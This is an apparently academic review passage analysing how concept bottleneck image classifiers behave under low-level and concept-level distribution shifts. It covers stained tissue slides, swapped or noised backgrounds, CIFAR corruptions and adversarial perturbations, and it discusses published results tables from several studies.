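Another reason Choi and colleagues compare Camelyon17 to a low-level shift is that adapting only the concept vectors worked particularly well, as it did for image corruptions. But this doesn't show that the true concepts stayed the same. If the concepts are colours, adaptation can move the vector for "purple" until the new hospital's slides score like the old ones. This may help the label predictor even if the new slides really are less purple.

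There was also little failure for adaptation to repair. The table shows accuracy before adaptation, averaged over the two classes. BiomedCLIP, the backbone in the main experiment, was trained on many kinds of medical images and text, while MedCLIP was trained on chest X-rays.

| Classifier | BiomedCLIP, source | BiomedCLIP, target | MedCLIP, source | MedCLIP, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 77.7% | 84.6% | 53.1% | 48.9% |
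| Linear probe | 92.1% | 93.7% | 79.9% | 68.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 89.1% | 89.7% | 76.9% | 67.4% |
| CBM with learned concepts | 97.0% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 88.7% |
| Label-free CBM | 94.2% | 91.8% | 79.2% | 66.3% |

With BiomedCLIP, three of the five classifiers did better on the new hospital's slides, including the post-hoc CBM, even though its vocabulary is the most exposed to staining. The other two CBMs lost 2.0 and 2.4 percentage points, and their worst-class accuracy fell by 3.2 and 4.0 points. The zero-shot classifier, which never used the source slides, gained 6.8 points, so the target slides may be easier, which could hide some of the harm.

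With MedCLIP, every classifier lost between 4 and 13 points on the same slides. The linear probe, which has no concepts, lost 11.5 points and the post-hoc CBM lost 9.6, so much of the loss probably comes from the features rather than the choice of concepts. The vocabulary determines whether the staining is a low-level or concept-level shift, but the damage it does, if any, depends heavily on the backbone.

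### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues built TravelingBirds from CUB, the standard bird dataset for CBMs, which contains photographs of 200 species. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph of a place. They assigned each species its own category of place and reshuffled the assignments for the test, so all black-billed cuckoos might be on forest paths in training and in coffee shops in the test.

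Swapping the background is a low-level shift here, although it would be a concept-level shift by Choi and colleagues' examples. The vocabulary contains only attributes of the bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the swap leaves the bird's pixels unchanged, so its true concepts stay the same. A change in the concept scores is therefore an encoder failure. Size might be an exception if an annotator judges it from the surroundings.

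The 2020 results fit this description. All three bottlenecks misclassified about half of the test images, fewer than the ordinary network did. They got about 7% of the concepts wrong, compared with just over 3% on the original photographs. With 112 concepts, that is about eight wrong concepts per image, up from about four. The comparison is approximate because the models for the two datasets were also trained on different images.

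These figures measure errors against labels that Koh and colleagues assigned to each species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that these species labels match the original annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Some labelled parts are hidden in the photograph, some birds differ from most of their species, and some annotations are wrong. An encoder that predicted only what is visible would therefore score about 82%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that accuracies well above this level require cues to the species. The background is one such cue in the TravelingBirds training set. An encoder that mistakes a cuckoo for another species because of the coffee shop in the background may then predict that species' attributes.

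A concept-level shift changes the true concepts but not the correct label. If the species label fixes all the concepts, no such shift is possible, and even painting a crow's wings green would be a low-level shift as long as the bird still counts as a crow. CUB can have concept-level shifts only if the true concepts are those of the individual photograph. TravelingBirds is a low-level shift whether the species or the photograph determines the true concepts.

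*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2025) uses TravelingBirds to test a network that learns to mask out unhelpful regions of an image. This network has no list of concepts, so the change of background is neither a low-level nor a concept-level shift for it.

### Backgrounds replaced with noise

A more recent test removes the background instead of making it misleading. In *Bridging Vision and Language Concepts through Optimal Transport Semantic Flow*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) replaced everything behind the objects in each image with randomly recoloured noise. They compared seven CBMs on CUB and on Places365, a dataset of scenes, and used the label-free method to produce the concepts for the six existing models. The table shows three of the seven. DOT-CBM and the new model, OTF-CBM, match concepts to parts of the image instead of scoring them from the image as a whole. OTF-CBM also penalises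 matching a concept to the background.

| Model | CUB, original | CUB, noise background | Places365, original | Places365, noise background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 78.3% | 30.1% | 44.8% | 21.3% |
| DOT-CBM | 85.3% | 67.5% | 50.6% | 42.1% |
| OTF-CBM | 89.9% | 82.0% | 55.1% | 50.5% |

On CUB, the new background is a low-level shift if the concepts describe only the bird. They probably do, because the label-free method leaves out its prompt about surroundings for bird data. In that case, the standard CBM's 48-point drop is mostly an encoder failure, and OTF-CBM's 8-point drop shows that an encoder can avoid most of it. Some of the drop may come from the noise itself, which is unlike anything in the training photographs. TravelingBirds avoids this problem by using photographs of real places.

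Zhang and colleagues' claim that the test preserves "semantic content" is doubtful for Places365, where, as they note, the evidence for a scene is often in the background. Replacing the background can remove things listed in the vocabulary, which makes the shift concept-level. It can also remove whatever distinguishes one kind of scene from another. The image then has no clear correct label, and the shift is neither low-level nor concept-level. A good model should lose some accuracy on such images. OTF-CBM loses 4.6 points, compared with 23.5 for the standard CBM, which shows that it relies less on the background, but on Places365 this is not always an advantage.

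### Would a fixed vocabulary help?

One could avoid this by classifying every change against a single vocabulary, regardless of which concepts the model scores. An obvious candidate is BRODEN, which *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes as a union of several annotated datasets. It has 1,197 labels for colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Each change would then have the same classification for every model, so results would be easier to compare across models.

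With BRODEN's list of concepts, very few shifts would remain low-level. BRODEN labels every pixel with one of eleven colour names, so fog, a sunset, a new stain or even strong noise would change some of the true concepts. Leaving out the colours would solve this, but then a new stain could count as a low-level shift even for a CBM that scores mostly colours. Any shorter list involves a similar choice. Choi and colleagues' assignment of datasets in effect relies on an unstated list that includes backgrounds but leaves out snow, blur and colour.

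A fixed vocabulary would also make it harder to find which part of a model has failed. Koh and colleagues' label predictor receives no score for the background, so the background affects its predictions only by distorting the encoder's scores for the bird. The fault is therefore in the encoder. But BRODEN includes scenes, so under that vocabulary TravelingBirds would count as a concept-level shift, and a researcher might look for the fault in the label predictor.

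Finally, someone has to build and check the list. Abid and colleagues generally collected 100 examples with each concept and 100 without it, then dropped two of their 170 concepts because the classifiers for them were not accurate enough. A general list also lacks specialised terms. BRODEN's sources cover everyday scenes, objects and textures, which are of little use for describing cancer cells.

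It seems better to describe the change in the same words for every model, for example "new background, same bird", and then compare that description with each model's list of concepts. This makes TravelingBirds a low-level shift for Koh and colleagues' models, but it would be a concept-level shift for a CBM that also scored "forest" or "indoors".

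## Image corruptions and the concept encoder

Mild noise and blur are low-level shifts for most vocabularies, so a concept score that changes under them suggests the encoder has failed. Most experiments with corrupted photographs measure only how much accuracy a CBM loses. A few also compare its concept scores before and after corruption and find changes that accuracy does not reveal.

### The corruption benchmarks

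Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote fifteen algorithms that imitate common faults in photographs. They fall into four families:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in dim light, shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause.
- Blur: poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera, and a camera that approaches its subject quickly.
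- Weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog, and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, local stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five severity levels. CIFAR10-C applies all fifteen corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images, and CIFAR100-C does the same for CIFAR-100. The images are for testing only, and Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the same corruptions.

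People recognise objects despite snow, blur or pixelation, so the correct label stays the same. The true concepts usually stay the same too, unless the concept vocabulary includes snow, fog or blurriness. Strong blur can also change the concepts, because it can erase a part as small as a beak from a 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR image. An annotator would then no longer say that a beak is visible, so the blur would no longer be a low-level shift for a model that scores beaks.

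Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish two kinds of robustness. Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy over the corruptions, weighted by how often they occur. Adversarial robustness is its accuracy under the worst small change that an attacker could choose. For a classifier f, a corruption t, and a pixel change δ with a size limit b, they are

corruption robustness = E_t[P(f(t(x)) = y)]

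adversarial robustness = min over ‖δ‖ < b of P(f(x + δ) = y)

A classifier can also do well on corrupted images simply because it was already more accurate on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore measure how much the error rises from clean to corrupted images. By that measure, the ResNets were slightly less robust than AlexNet, an older network, although they made fewer errors on corrupted images.

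### From pixels to concept scores

Suppose a corruption t changes the features of an image x by Δ, so that φ(t(x)) = φ(x) + Δ. In a linear CBM, the concept scores then change by CΔ and the logits by WCΔ. Each concept score changes by the component of Δ along its concept vector.

Suppose noise lowers the pond duck's score for "webbed feet" from 0.8 to 0.6 and raises its score for "water background" from 0.6 to 1.0. With weights of 2 and 1, the waterbird logit is 2 × 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.2, the same as before, so neither the prediction nor the model's confidence shows that both scores are wrong.

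The bottleneck filters out any part of the feature shift Δ that is perpendicular to every concept vector. A linear probe also filters out part of the shift. A probe for ten classes computes ten logits, so it responds to at most ten independent directions in the 768-dimensional feature space, and a linear CBM for the same classes has the same limit. The concepts restrict which directions the CBM can use, but this helps only if corruptions move the features less along those directions. The usual ways of finding concept vectors do not select for this, since the example images contain no deliberate corruption.

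### Accuracy at severity two

Choi and colleagues compared three CBMs with a linear probe and zero-shot prediction on the same backbone. The table shows accuracy on clean images, average accuracy over the fifteen corruptions at severity two, and the loss in percentage points.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR10-C | Loss | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR100-C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 91.18% | 66.68% | 24.50 | 62.73% | 51.90% | 10.83 |
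| Linear probe | 93.26% | 84.11% | 9.15 | 66.67% | 55.30% | 11.37 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 92.55% | 82.61% | 9.94 | 65.98% | 51.53% | 14.45 |
| CBM with learned concepts | 96.26% | 89.76% | 6.50 | 83.87% | 72.33% | 11.54 |
| Label-free CBM | 95.24% | 81.22% | 14.02 | 68.36% | 52.16% | 16.20 |

The bottleneck's effect on robustness to image corruptions varies with the type of CBM and the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the post-hoc CBM lost about as much accuracy as the probe, the CBM with learned concepts lost less, and the label-free CBM lost more. On CIFAR-100, the post-hoc and label-free CBMs lost 3 to 5 points more than the probe, while the CBM with learned concepts lost about the same. The label-free CBM was more accurate than the probe on the clean images of both datasets but less accurate on the corrupted ones. The zero-shot figure for CIFAR10-C is uncertain, with a standard error of almost 16 points.

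Worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 followed a similar pattern. It fell by 17 points for both the probe and the post-hoc CBM, by 13 for the CBM with learned concepts, and by 21 for the label-free CBM.

The CBM with learned concepts looks less impressive when we compare error rates. Its error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.7% to 10.2%, a factor of 2.7, while the probe's rose by a factor of 2.4. This CBM is the most accurate of the three, but its concepts have no names. Choi and colleagues suggest that it is accurate because its training optimises the concept layer for accuracy, so that the layer works like an additional network layer.

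Each CBM used the same label predictor for clean and corrupted images, so its drop in accuracy must come from changed concept scores. The concept vectors did not necessarily cause the drop. The probe has no concepts and still lost 9 points on CIFAR10-C, which suggests that much of the damage occurs in the backbone.

Studies of robustness usually use severity five. Choi and colleagues chose severity two because at severity five the backbone's predictions were too poor to serve as pseudo-labels for their adaptation method. They also used a version of CLIP fine-tuned to resist small adversarial changes to the pixels. The ranking in the table could therefore change with stronger corruption or an ordinary CLIP model. The averages also don't show how results differ between types of corruption, such as noise and a change in brightness.

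Their only experiment at severity five added Gaussian noise to Metashift, the cat and dog photographs whose surroundings change. The post-hoc CBM reached 89.0% and the linear probe 83.5%. Both did worse in the target domain without the noise, at 84.5% and 80.4%. The noise may have hidden some of the misleading surroundings. Because the experiment combines a corruption with a change of surroundings, the CBM's lead is weak evidence that concepts help against strong noise.

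### Which concepts stay active

In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) compared the concepts themselves on CIFAR100-C. Their model places images and concepts in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies, which branch into more and more specific concepts. Each concept has a cone, wide for a general concept such as "animal" and narrow for a specific one. A concept is active if the image lies inside its cone, with some tolerance. Otherwise, its score is zero.

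For each image, they listed the active concepts before and after corruption and computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity is the number of concepts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no concepts. If 20 concepts are active in each image, a similarity of 0.3 means that about 9 of the original 20 remain, and 0.7 means that 16 or 17 do.

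The comparison model was a label-free CBM in ordinary space. All its concept scores can be nonzero, so Uyterlinde and colleagues set a threshold that made its average number of active concepts match the hyperbolic model's. At severity one, the mildest, the label-free model's similarity fell as low as 0.3 on noise, which means that barely visible noise replaced more than half of its active concepts. The hyperbolic model's similarity was about 0.3 higher on average, and it was more accurate on 13 of the 15 corruptions.

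The gap was about 0.35 at both severity three and severity five. At severity five the hyperbolic model's similarity was still above 0.7, which implies a value somewhat above 0.35 for the label-free model. The gap in the hyperbolic model's favor barely grew between severities one and five, so similarity must have fallen by about as much in both models as the corruption became stronger.

Jaccard similarity is a limited measure of encoder failure because it ignores the size of concept scores. A concept can lose most of its score and stay in the set, while another just above the threshold can drop out after a tiny change. Like any comparison of paired images, it also cannot show whether the original concepts were right.

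The threshold may also put the label-free model at a disadvantage. When Uyterlinde and colleagues kept only its five highest scores per image, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 39.7% to 25.0%, although keeping fifty did not lower it. They acknowledge that they only partly separated the effect of the curved space from that of the new scoring rule.

### Attacks on the concepts

*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) studies image changes that, unlike corruptions, are designed to fool a particular model. Each attack searches for a change to the pixels that is too small to see and alters the predicted concepts as much as possible while keeping the predicted class the same. A concept counts as present if its score exceeds a threshold. An erasure attack pushes present concepts below the threshold, an introduction attack pushes absent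 ones above it, and a confounding attack does both.

In one example, an attack on a knee x-ray raises the concept score for a bone spur to a very high value while the predicted severity of the arthritis stays the same. A doctor who trusts that score might then prescribe medicine or even surgery for a spur that doesn't exist.

These attacks are low-level shifts because an annotator would give the same answers before and after the attack. They cause a pure encoder failure, which no accuracy test can detect because the predicted class never changes.

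Sinha and colleagues found that joint training produced less robust concepts than sequential training. They attribute this to jointly trained concepts being more likely to have spurious correlations with the predictions. They propose adversarial training as a defence, along with a hybrid schedule that trains only the concept encoder for the first half of training and the whole model for the second.

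Rasheed and colleagues (2024) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about robustness. They found, according to *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), that CBMs, particularly sequentially trained ones, classified more images correctly under weak to moderate attacks than networks without a bottleneck. They attributed this to the bottleneck removing inessential variation.

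The two results are compatible. Rasheed and colleagues measured whether an attack changes the label, while Sinha and colleagues kept the label fixed and measured whether the concepts changed. A CBM can keep its label while its concepts change, as in the noisy duck example. Sinha and colleagues compared CBMs with each other, so their results do not show that adding a bottleneck makes predictions less robust. Both groups favour sequential over joint training.

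### Geometric and semantic perturbations

Zhang and colleagues argue that the apparent conflict comes from mixing different measures and different kinds of perturbation, and they built an experiment to separate them. It uses an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture. They inserted a layer of concepts into the generator, so they could change an image in two ways:

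- A geometric perturbation adds a small random vector, of length at most ε, to the latent code.
- A semantic perturbation picks τ concepts at random and switches each from present to absent or the reverse before the generator draws the image.

They compared a ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, with a post-hoc CBM on the same backbone. One generator drew birds with 15 concepts from CUB. The other drew images for RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten everyday classes and 18 attributes. They kept only images on which both classifiers initially agreed and used three measures:

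- The concept flip rate is the average number of concepts whose state changes in the generator. It stands in for a change in the true concepts.
- The prediction flip rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes.
- Decision function sensitivity is the average distance between the CBM's concept scores before and after the change, √Σᵢ(vᵢ − v′ᵢ)².

Together, the concept flip rate and the sensitivity roughly correspond to the earlier comparison of true concepts with scores. They cannot show whether the right scores changed, however, because each reduces all the concepts to a single number. The results on CUB were as follows:

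| Perturbation | Concepts flipped | Predictions flipped, ResNet-50 | Predictions flipped, CBM | Change in CBM's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, ε = 0.05 | 0.40 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 1.28 |
| Geometric, ε = 0.1 | 0.79 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 1.59 |
| Geometric, ε = 0.3 | 2.14 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 3.26 |
| Geometric, ε = 0.5 | 3.15 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 4.08 |
| Geometric, ε = 0.8 | 4.10 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 4.84 |
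| Semantic, τ = 1 | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% | 1.87 |
| Semantic, τ = 2 | 2 | 58.4% | 60.9% | 2.57 |
| Semantic, τ = 5 | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% | 3.61 |
| Semantic, τ = 10 | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 4.46 |

The CBM changed its prediction more often in all nine settings, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. Each difference was statistically significant on its own, with p-values between 0.004 and 0.025. Because running nine tests raises the chance of a false positive, Zhang and colleagues applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction. Only the difference at τ = 5 remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.032. Even this result is tentative, because the test treats five random subsets of 200 images as independent measurements although the subsets can overlap.

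Across the experiment, prediction flips tracked the change in the CBM's scores more closely than they tracked the number of flipped concepts. For example, a geometric perturbation of 0.5 flipped 3.15 concepts on average, but it moved the scores further and changed more predictions than a semantic perturbation that flipped 5 concepts.

On RIVAL-10, neither classifier changed more than 0.02% of its predictions under any geometric perturbation. Even flipping ten concepts changed only 6.2% of predictions for ResNet-50 and 6.1% for the CBM. The ten classes differ so much that the test could hardly distinguish the models.

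Zhang and colleagues therefore made the task harder by adding classes that resemble the original ten. With ten added classes and a geometric perturbation of 0.5, the bottleneck lowered the share of predictions that changed from 9.9% to 7.4% for ResNet-50. It raised the share from 9.1% to 12.2% when the backbone was DenseNet-161, another image classifier. As with the tissue slides, the result depends on the backbone as well as on the concepts.

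Adding concepts to the vocabulary had no consistent effect either. With ten concepts flipped on the original RIVAL-10 task, the CBM was slightly more stable than ResNet-50 with a 27-concept vocabulary (9.3% versus 9.4%) and slightly less stable with a 36-concept vocabulary (3.1% versus 2.7%).

### Certified robustness and attacks through the generator

Random perturbations can miss the most harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly perturbed copies of an input and takes a vote. If the winning class has a large enough lead, no perturbation below a certain size can change the outcome of the vote. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in the latent code, this certified radius is

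R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two classes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.13. In practice, they replaced the shares with cautious estimates from 1,000 copies, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. It applies to the vote and not to the original classifier's single prediction.

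On CUB, the CBM had a smaller certified geometric radius than ResNet-50 at every noise level. At σ = 0.1, the radius averaged 0.092 for the CBM and 0.103 for ResNet-50, and the vote matched the original label on 77.2% of images for the CBM and 81.7% for ResNet-50. For semantic perturbations, the vote is over copies with randomly flipped concepts, and the radius is the number of further flips that cannot change the vote. This radius averaged less than 0.01 on CUB for both classifiers, so almost no image had a guarantee against even one flip. On RIVAL-10, both classifiers tolerated about three flips when each concept had a 20% chance of flipping in the copies, and their geometric radii were nearly identical.

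A direct attack gave a different picture. Zhang and colleagues searched for the most harmful small change to the latent code or to the generator's concept layer for CUB, and measured how many predictions stayed correct:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Latent code, limit 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code, limit 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Concept layer, limit 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Concept layer, limit 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

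The CBM was more robust to attacks on the latent code but less robust to attacks on the concept layer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck reduces irrelevant variation but also gives attackers another part of the model to attack. They use this to reconcile the results of Rasheed and colleagues with those of Sinha and colleagues.

The evidence for a new point of entry is weak. The attack changes the generator's concepts, not the CBM's, and both classifiers receive only the finished image. The CBM's lower accuracy shows that it is more sensitive to changes in the attributes an image depicts, which can be appropriate for a model that predicts from attributes. The different measures explain the earlier disagreement better than this experiment does, because both earlier studies concerned ordinary adversarial attacks, while Zhang and colleagues attacked a post-hoc CBM through a generator.

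### How the perturbations fit the two kinds of shift

Geometric and semantic perturbations sound like low-level and concept-level shifts, but they match only in part:

| Change to the image | True concepts | Correct label | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild corruption | Usually the same | Same | Usually low-level |
| Sinha and colleagues' attacks | Same | Same | Low-level |
| Geometric perturbation | Often change | May change | Depends on the image |
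| Semantic perturbation | Change by design | May change | Concept-level if the label stays the same |

A geometric perturbation of 0.8 flipped about 4 of the 15 bird concepts on average, so it was generally not a low-level shift. The smallest perturbation, 0.05, came closer to one. It flipped 0.40 concepts on average, so at least 60% of the images kept all 15. Even these images may show a different bird, because 15 concepts cannot describe everything that distinguishes 200 species. Neither perturbation adds noise or blur to a finished image, so the experiment is weak evidence about CIFAR10-C. Zhang and colleagues note that it does not replace tests that change the pixels.

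Semantic perturbations change the concepts, but a concept-level shift must also leave the correct label unchanged. This is doubtful on CUB, because a bird with five altered attributes may belong to another species. The prediction flip rate counts every changed prediction as instability, even if the new species is correct, so the CBM's 80.1% at τ = 5 is not an error rate. RIVAL-10 fits the definition better because its classes are broad enough that an object can often gain or lose an attribute and remain in its class. With five flipped concepts, both classifiers changed only about 0.7% of their predictions on RIVAL-10.

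## Swapped backgrounds and the label predictor

When a lawn replaces the pond behind a duck, an accurate encoder lowers the score for "water background". Whether the model still predicts "waterbird" depends mainly on how much weight the label predictor gives the background. Most of the evidence comes from two image datasets, Waterbirds and MetaShift, which researchers have adapted in different ways.

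### The original datasets

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that combines bird photographs from CUB with photographs of places. Each image shows a waterbird or a landbird in front of water or land, so class and background together define four groups. In the 4,795 training images, about 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land.

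An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3% accuracy on test images with the same mix of backgrounds, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. It had fitted the exceptions in the training set without learning a rule that worked for new ones. Sagawa and colleagues raised this worst-group accuracy to 84.6% by minimising the error on the worst group instead of the average error and penalising large weights much more strongly. Their method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), requires the background label of every training image.

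*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) sorts unedited photographs from Visual Genome, which lists the objects in each image, into 12,868 sets by class and context, such as "cat with sink". It links two sets X and Y of the same class according to their overlap, |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|), and uses the resulting network to measure how far apart any two contexts are.

In one of Liang and Zou's tasks, a classifier learned to tell cats from dogs. The training cats were on sofas and beds, and the test set contained 129 photographs of dogs with shelves. Liang and Zou varied only the contexts of the training dogs. As the distance between those contexts and the shelves grew from 0.44 to 1.43, an ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 24.0%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. At the largest distance, the network mistook most of the dogs for cats, probably because shelves, like sofas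 and beds, are indoor furniture.

### The versions that Choi and colleagues used

Choi and colleagues made Waterbirds harsher by removing the exceptions from the source domain and reversing every background in the target domain.

In the source domain of their version of MetaShift, cats appear with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes. In the target domain, both appear with shelves. The description also mentions 10% of images with the opposite pairing, such as dogs on sofas, but is ambiguous about how these enter the source data.

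In the Waterbirds target domain, the background becomes evidence for the wrong class, whereas in the MetaShift target domain, most of the old evidence disappears and both classes share a new setting.

### From a correct score to a wrong label

Suppose a label predictor gives "webbed feet" the weight w₁ and "water background" the weight w₂. The duck on the lawn scores 0.8 for webbed feet and −0.6 for water background, both correctly. Its waterbird logit is

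0.8w₁ − 0.6w₂

The model predicts "waterbird" only if this is positive, which requires w₂ to be less than 4/3 of w₁. Nothing in Choi and colleagues' source domain enforces that limit. Every waterbird there has both webbed feet and water behind it, so a predictor that uses only the background makes no mistakes. The predictor may even favour the background, because it fills much of the image, while the feet are often hidden. Post-hoc CBMs also penalise the use of many concepts, which makes the predictor less likely to spread its weight over both. In the original Waterbirds, a predictor that uses only the background does misclassify the exceptions, but these are only 5% of the training images.

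A neutral background does less harm than one associated with another class. Suppose a model predicts "cat" when the logit is positive and "dog" otherwise, with weights of 1 for "slit pupils", 2 for "sofa" and −2 for "bench". A cat on a sofa scores 0.5 for "slit pupils", 0.6 for "sofa" and 0 for "bench", which gives a logit of 1.7. On a shelf, the "sofa" score drops to 0 and the logit to 0.5, so the prediction is still correct. On a bench, the "sofa" score is also 0 but the "bench" score is 0.6, so the logit is −0.7 and the model predicts "dog".

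### Accuracy after the change of background

The table shows Choi and colleagues' results before any adaptation, averaged over the two classes. The losses are in percentage points.

| Classifier | Waterbirds, source | Waterbirds, target | Loss | MetaShift, source | MetaShift, target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 82.61% | 61.06% | 21.55 | 95.72% | 94.65% | 1.07 |
| Linear probe | 97.43% | 54.10% | 43.33 | 97.27% | 80.39% | 16.88 |
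| Post-hoc CBM | 97.78% | 32.03% | 65.75 | 97.94% | 84.45% | 13.49 |
| CBM with learned concepts | 98.80% | 45.03% | 53.77 | 97.18% | 90.53% | 6.65 |
| Label-free CBM | 98.80% | 46.18% | 52.62 | 98.02% | 83.72% | 14.30 |

Choi and colleagues write that under concept-level shift the accuracy of concept-based predictions "suffers an even more drastic drop" and falls behind that of classifiers without concepts. This is true on Waterbirds, where all three CBMs lost more accuracy than the linear probe. On MetaShift, all three lost less than the probe and were more accurate in the target domain. The label-free CBM's lead over the probe is small compared with its standard error of 2.2 points, but the CBM with learned concepts leads by 10 points, well outside the error.

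The post-hoc CBM's 32% accuracy on Waterbirds supports the explanation that the encoder registers the new background. If the swap had only scrambled the concept scores, accuracy should have fallen towards 50%. To do much worse than guessing, a model needs scores that still carry information about the background and weights that link that background to the wrong label. The explanation also fits Choi and colleagues' finding that adapting the label predictor helped on these datasets, while adapting the concept vectors had little effect.

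Training on the source domain caused much of the accuracy loss. The zero-shot classifier, which skips that training, was the most accurate in both target domains. It still lost 22 points on Waterbirds but only 1 on MetaShift. The class names may explain the difference, because CLIP probably matches a picture of water to the word "waterbird" better than to "landbird", whichever bird is in it, while the words "cat" and "dog" don't mention a background.

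### Why the two datasets disagree

The most obvious reason for the larger losses on Waterbirds is that the backgrounds were reversed. The post-hoc CBM for MetaShift also depended on surroundings. According to Choi and colleagues, the concepts that contributed most to "cat" were mainly household objects, which contributed nothing to "dog". Even so, the model lost only 13 points when the sofas and beds were absent.

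Shelves are not completely neutral, though. The post-hoc CBM's accuracy was 73.9% on its worse class, which implies about 95% on the other, so nearly all the new errors were in one class. If a shelf raises the scores for household objects, that class should be dogs, as in Liang and Zou's experiment.

The reversal does not explain why CBMs did worse than the probe on Waterbirds. One reason, at least for the post-hoc CBM, is that its concept bank lacks bird concepts. The bank's colours and textures can describe plumage, but they separate the two classes poorly. The probe could use any direction in CLIP's features, including those that encode a beak or a body shape, and it was 22 points more accurate. This CBM's incomplete concept set contributed to its failure as much as the label predictor did.

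The missing concepts cannot explain the whole drop. The CBM with learned concepts and the CBM with label-free concepts did not take their concepts from this bank, yet both fell to about 45%. The probe, which had access to all the features, fell to 54%.

Enouen and Galhotra test this more directly. They object that Choi and colleagues' bank leaves nothing useful once a user removes the spurious concepts, so they added the attributes from CUB, such as beak shapes and wing colours, bringing the total to 533 concepts. On the original Waterbirds, their post-hoc CBM still had a worst-group accuracy of only 25.8%. Its most important concepts for "waterbird" included "hooked seabird beak" and "gull-like body", but also "harbor" and "lake". Bird concepts make a better label predictor possible, but they do not prevent the trained predictor from also relying on the background.

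### Deleting the background concepts

If a label predictor relies on "lake", an obvious remedy is to delete that concept. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, tested this on the original Waterbirds with Enouen and Galhotra's list of concepts. They compared a linear CBM with their own model, the Hoeffding CBM, which computes the logit of a class as

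logit = c + f₁(v₁) + f₂(v₂) + … + fₘ(vₘ)

Here c is a constant, v₁ to vₘ are the concept scores and each f is a curve instead of a straight line. A typical curve is flat for low scores, changes steeply around a threshold and is flat again for high scores, which suits concepts that are either present or absent. To obtain the curves, Bénard and colleagues train an ensemble of decision trees on the scores and use the Hoeffding decomposition to split its output into one curve per concept. They keep the concepts whose curves vary most, here ten per class, and retrain on those alone.

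The Hoeffding CBM selected four bird concepts, including "duck-like body". The other six concepts for each class were backgrounds and textures, such as "harbor", "sea" and "tree". The table shows test accuracy in each group before and after the non-bird concepts were deleted.

| Model | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
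| Linear CBM, all concepts | 61.2% | 22.1% | 99.7% | 88.3% | 67.8% |
| Linear CBM, deletion only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Linear CBM, deletion and retraining | 74.5% | 35.2% | 99.6% | 77.3% | 71.6% |
| Hoeffding CBM, all concepts | 58.0% | 34.9% | 99.6% | 89.3% | 70.4% |
| Hoeffding CBM, deletion only | 97.7% | 11.7% | 100.0% | 36.1% | 61.4% |
| Hoeffding CBM, deletion and retraining | 68.1% | 41.3% | 98.9% | 82.7% | 72.7% |

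The first row allows a rough comparison with Choi and colleagues. Their target domain has 2,897 images, exactly half of the original test set, so it probably consists of the birds on mismatched backgrounds. The linear CBM's average over those two groups is 41.7%, against 32.0% for their post-hoc CBM. Both models use CLIP, but the linear CBM had bird concepts to choose from and some exceptions in its training data. (Bénard and colleagues describe the mismatched groups as unseen in training, although the standard training set contains 240 such images.)

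Deletion without retraining made both models worse on average. The Hoeffding CBM began to label almost everything a landbird, which helped with landbirds on water but ruined its accuracy on waterbirds. To see how this can happen, suppose the waterbird logit is 2 × beak + 4 × lake − 3, with scores between 0 and 1. A duck on a lake that scores 0.8 for "beak" and 0.9 for "lake" has a logit of 2.2. Without "lake", the logit is −1.4, and even a perfect beak score would only raise it to −1, because the constant of −3 is too low without the "lake" term to offset it. Retraining could change the constant to −1, which would give the duck a logit of 0.6 and a landbird with a beak score of 0.2 a logit of −0.6.

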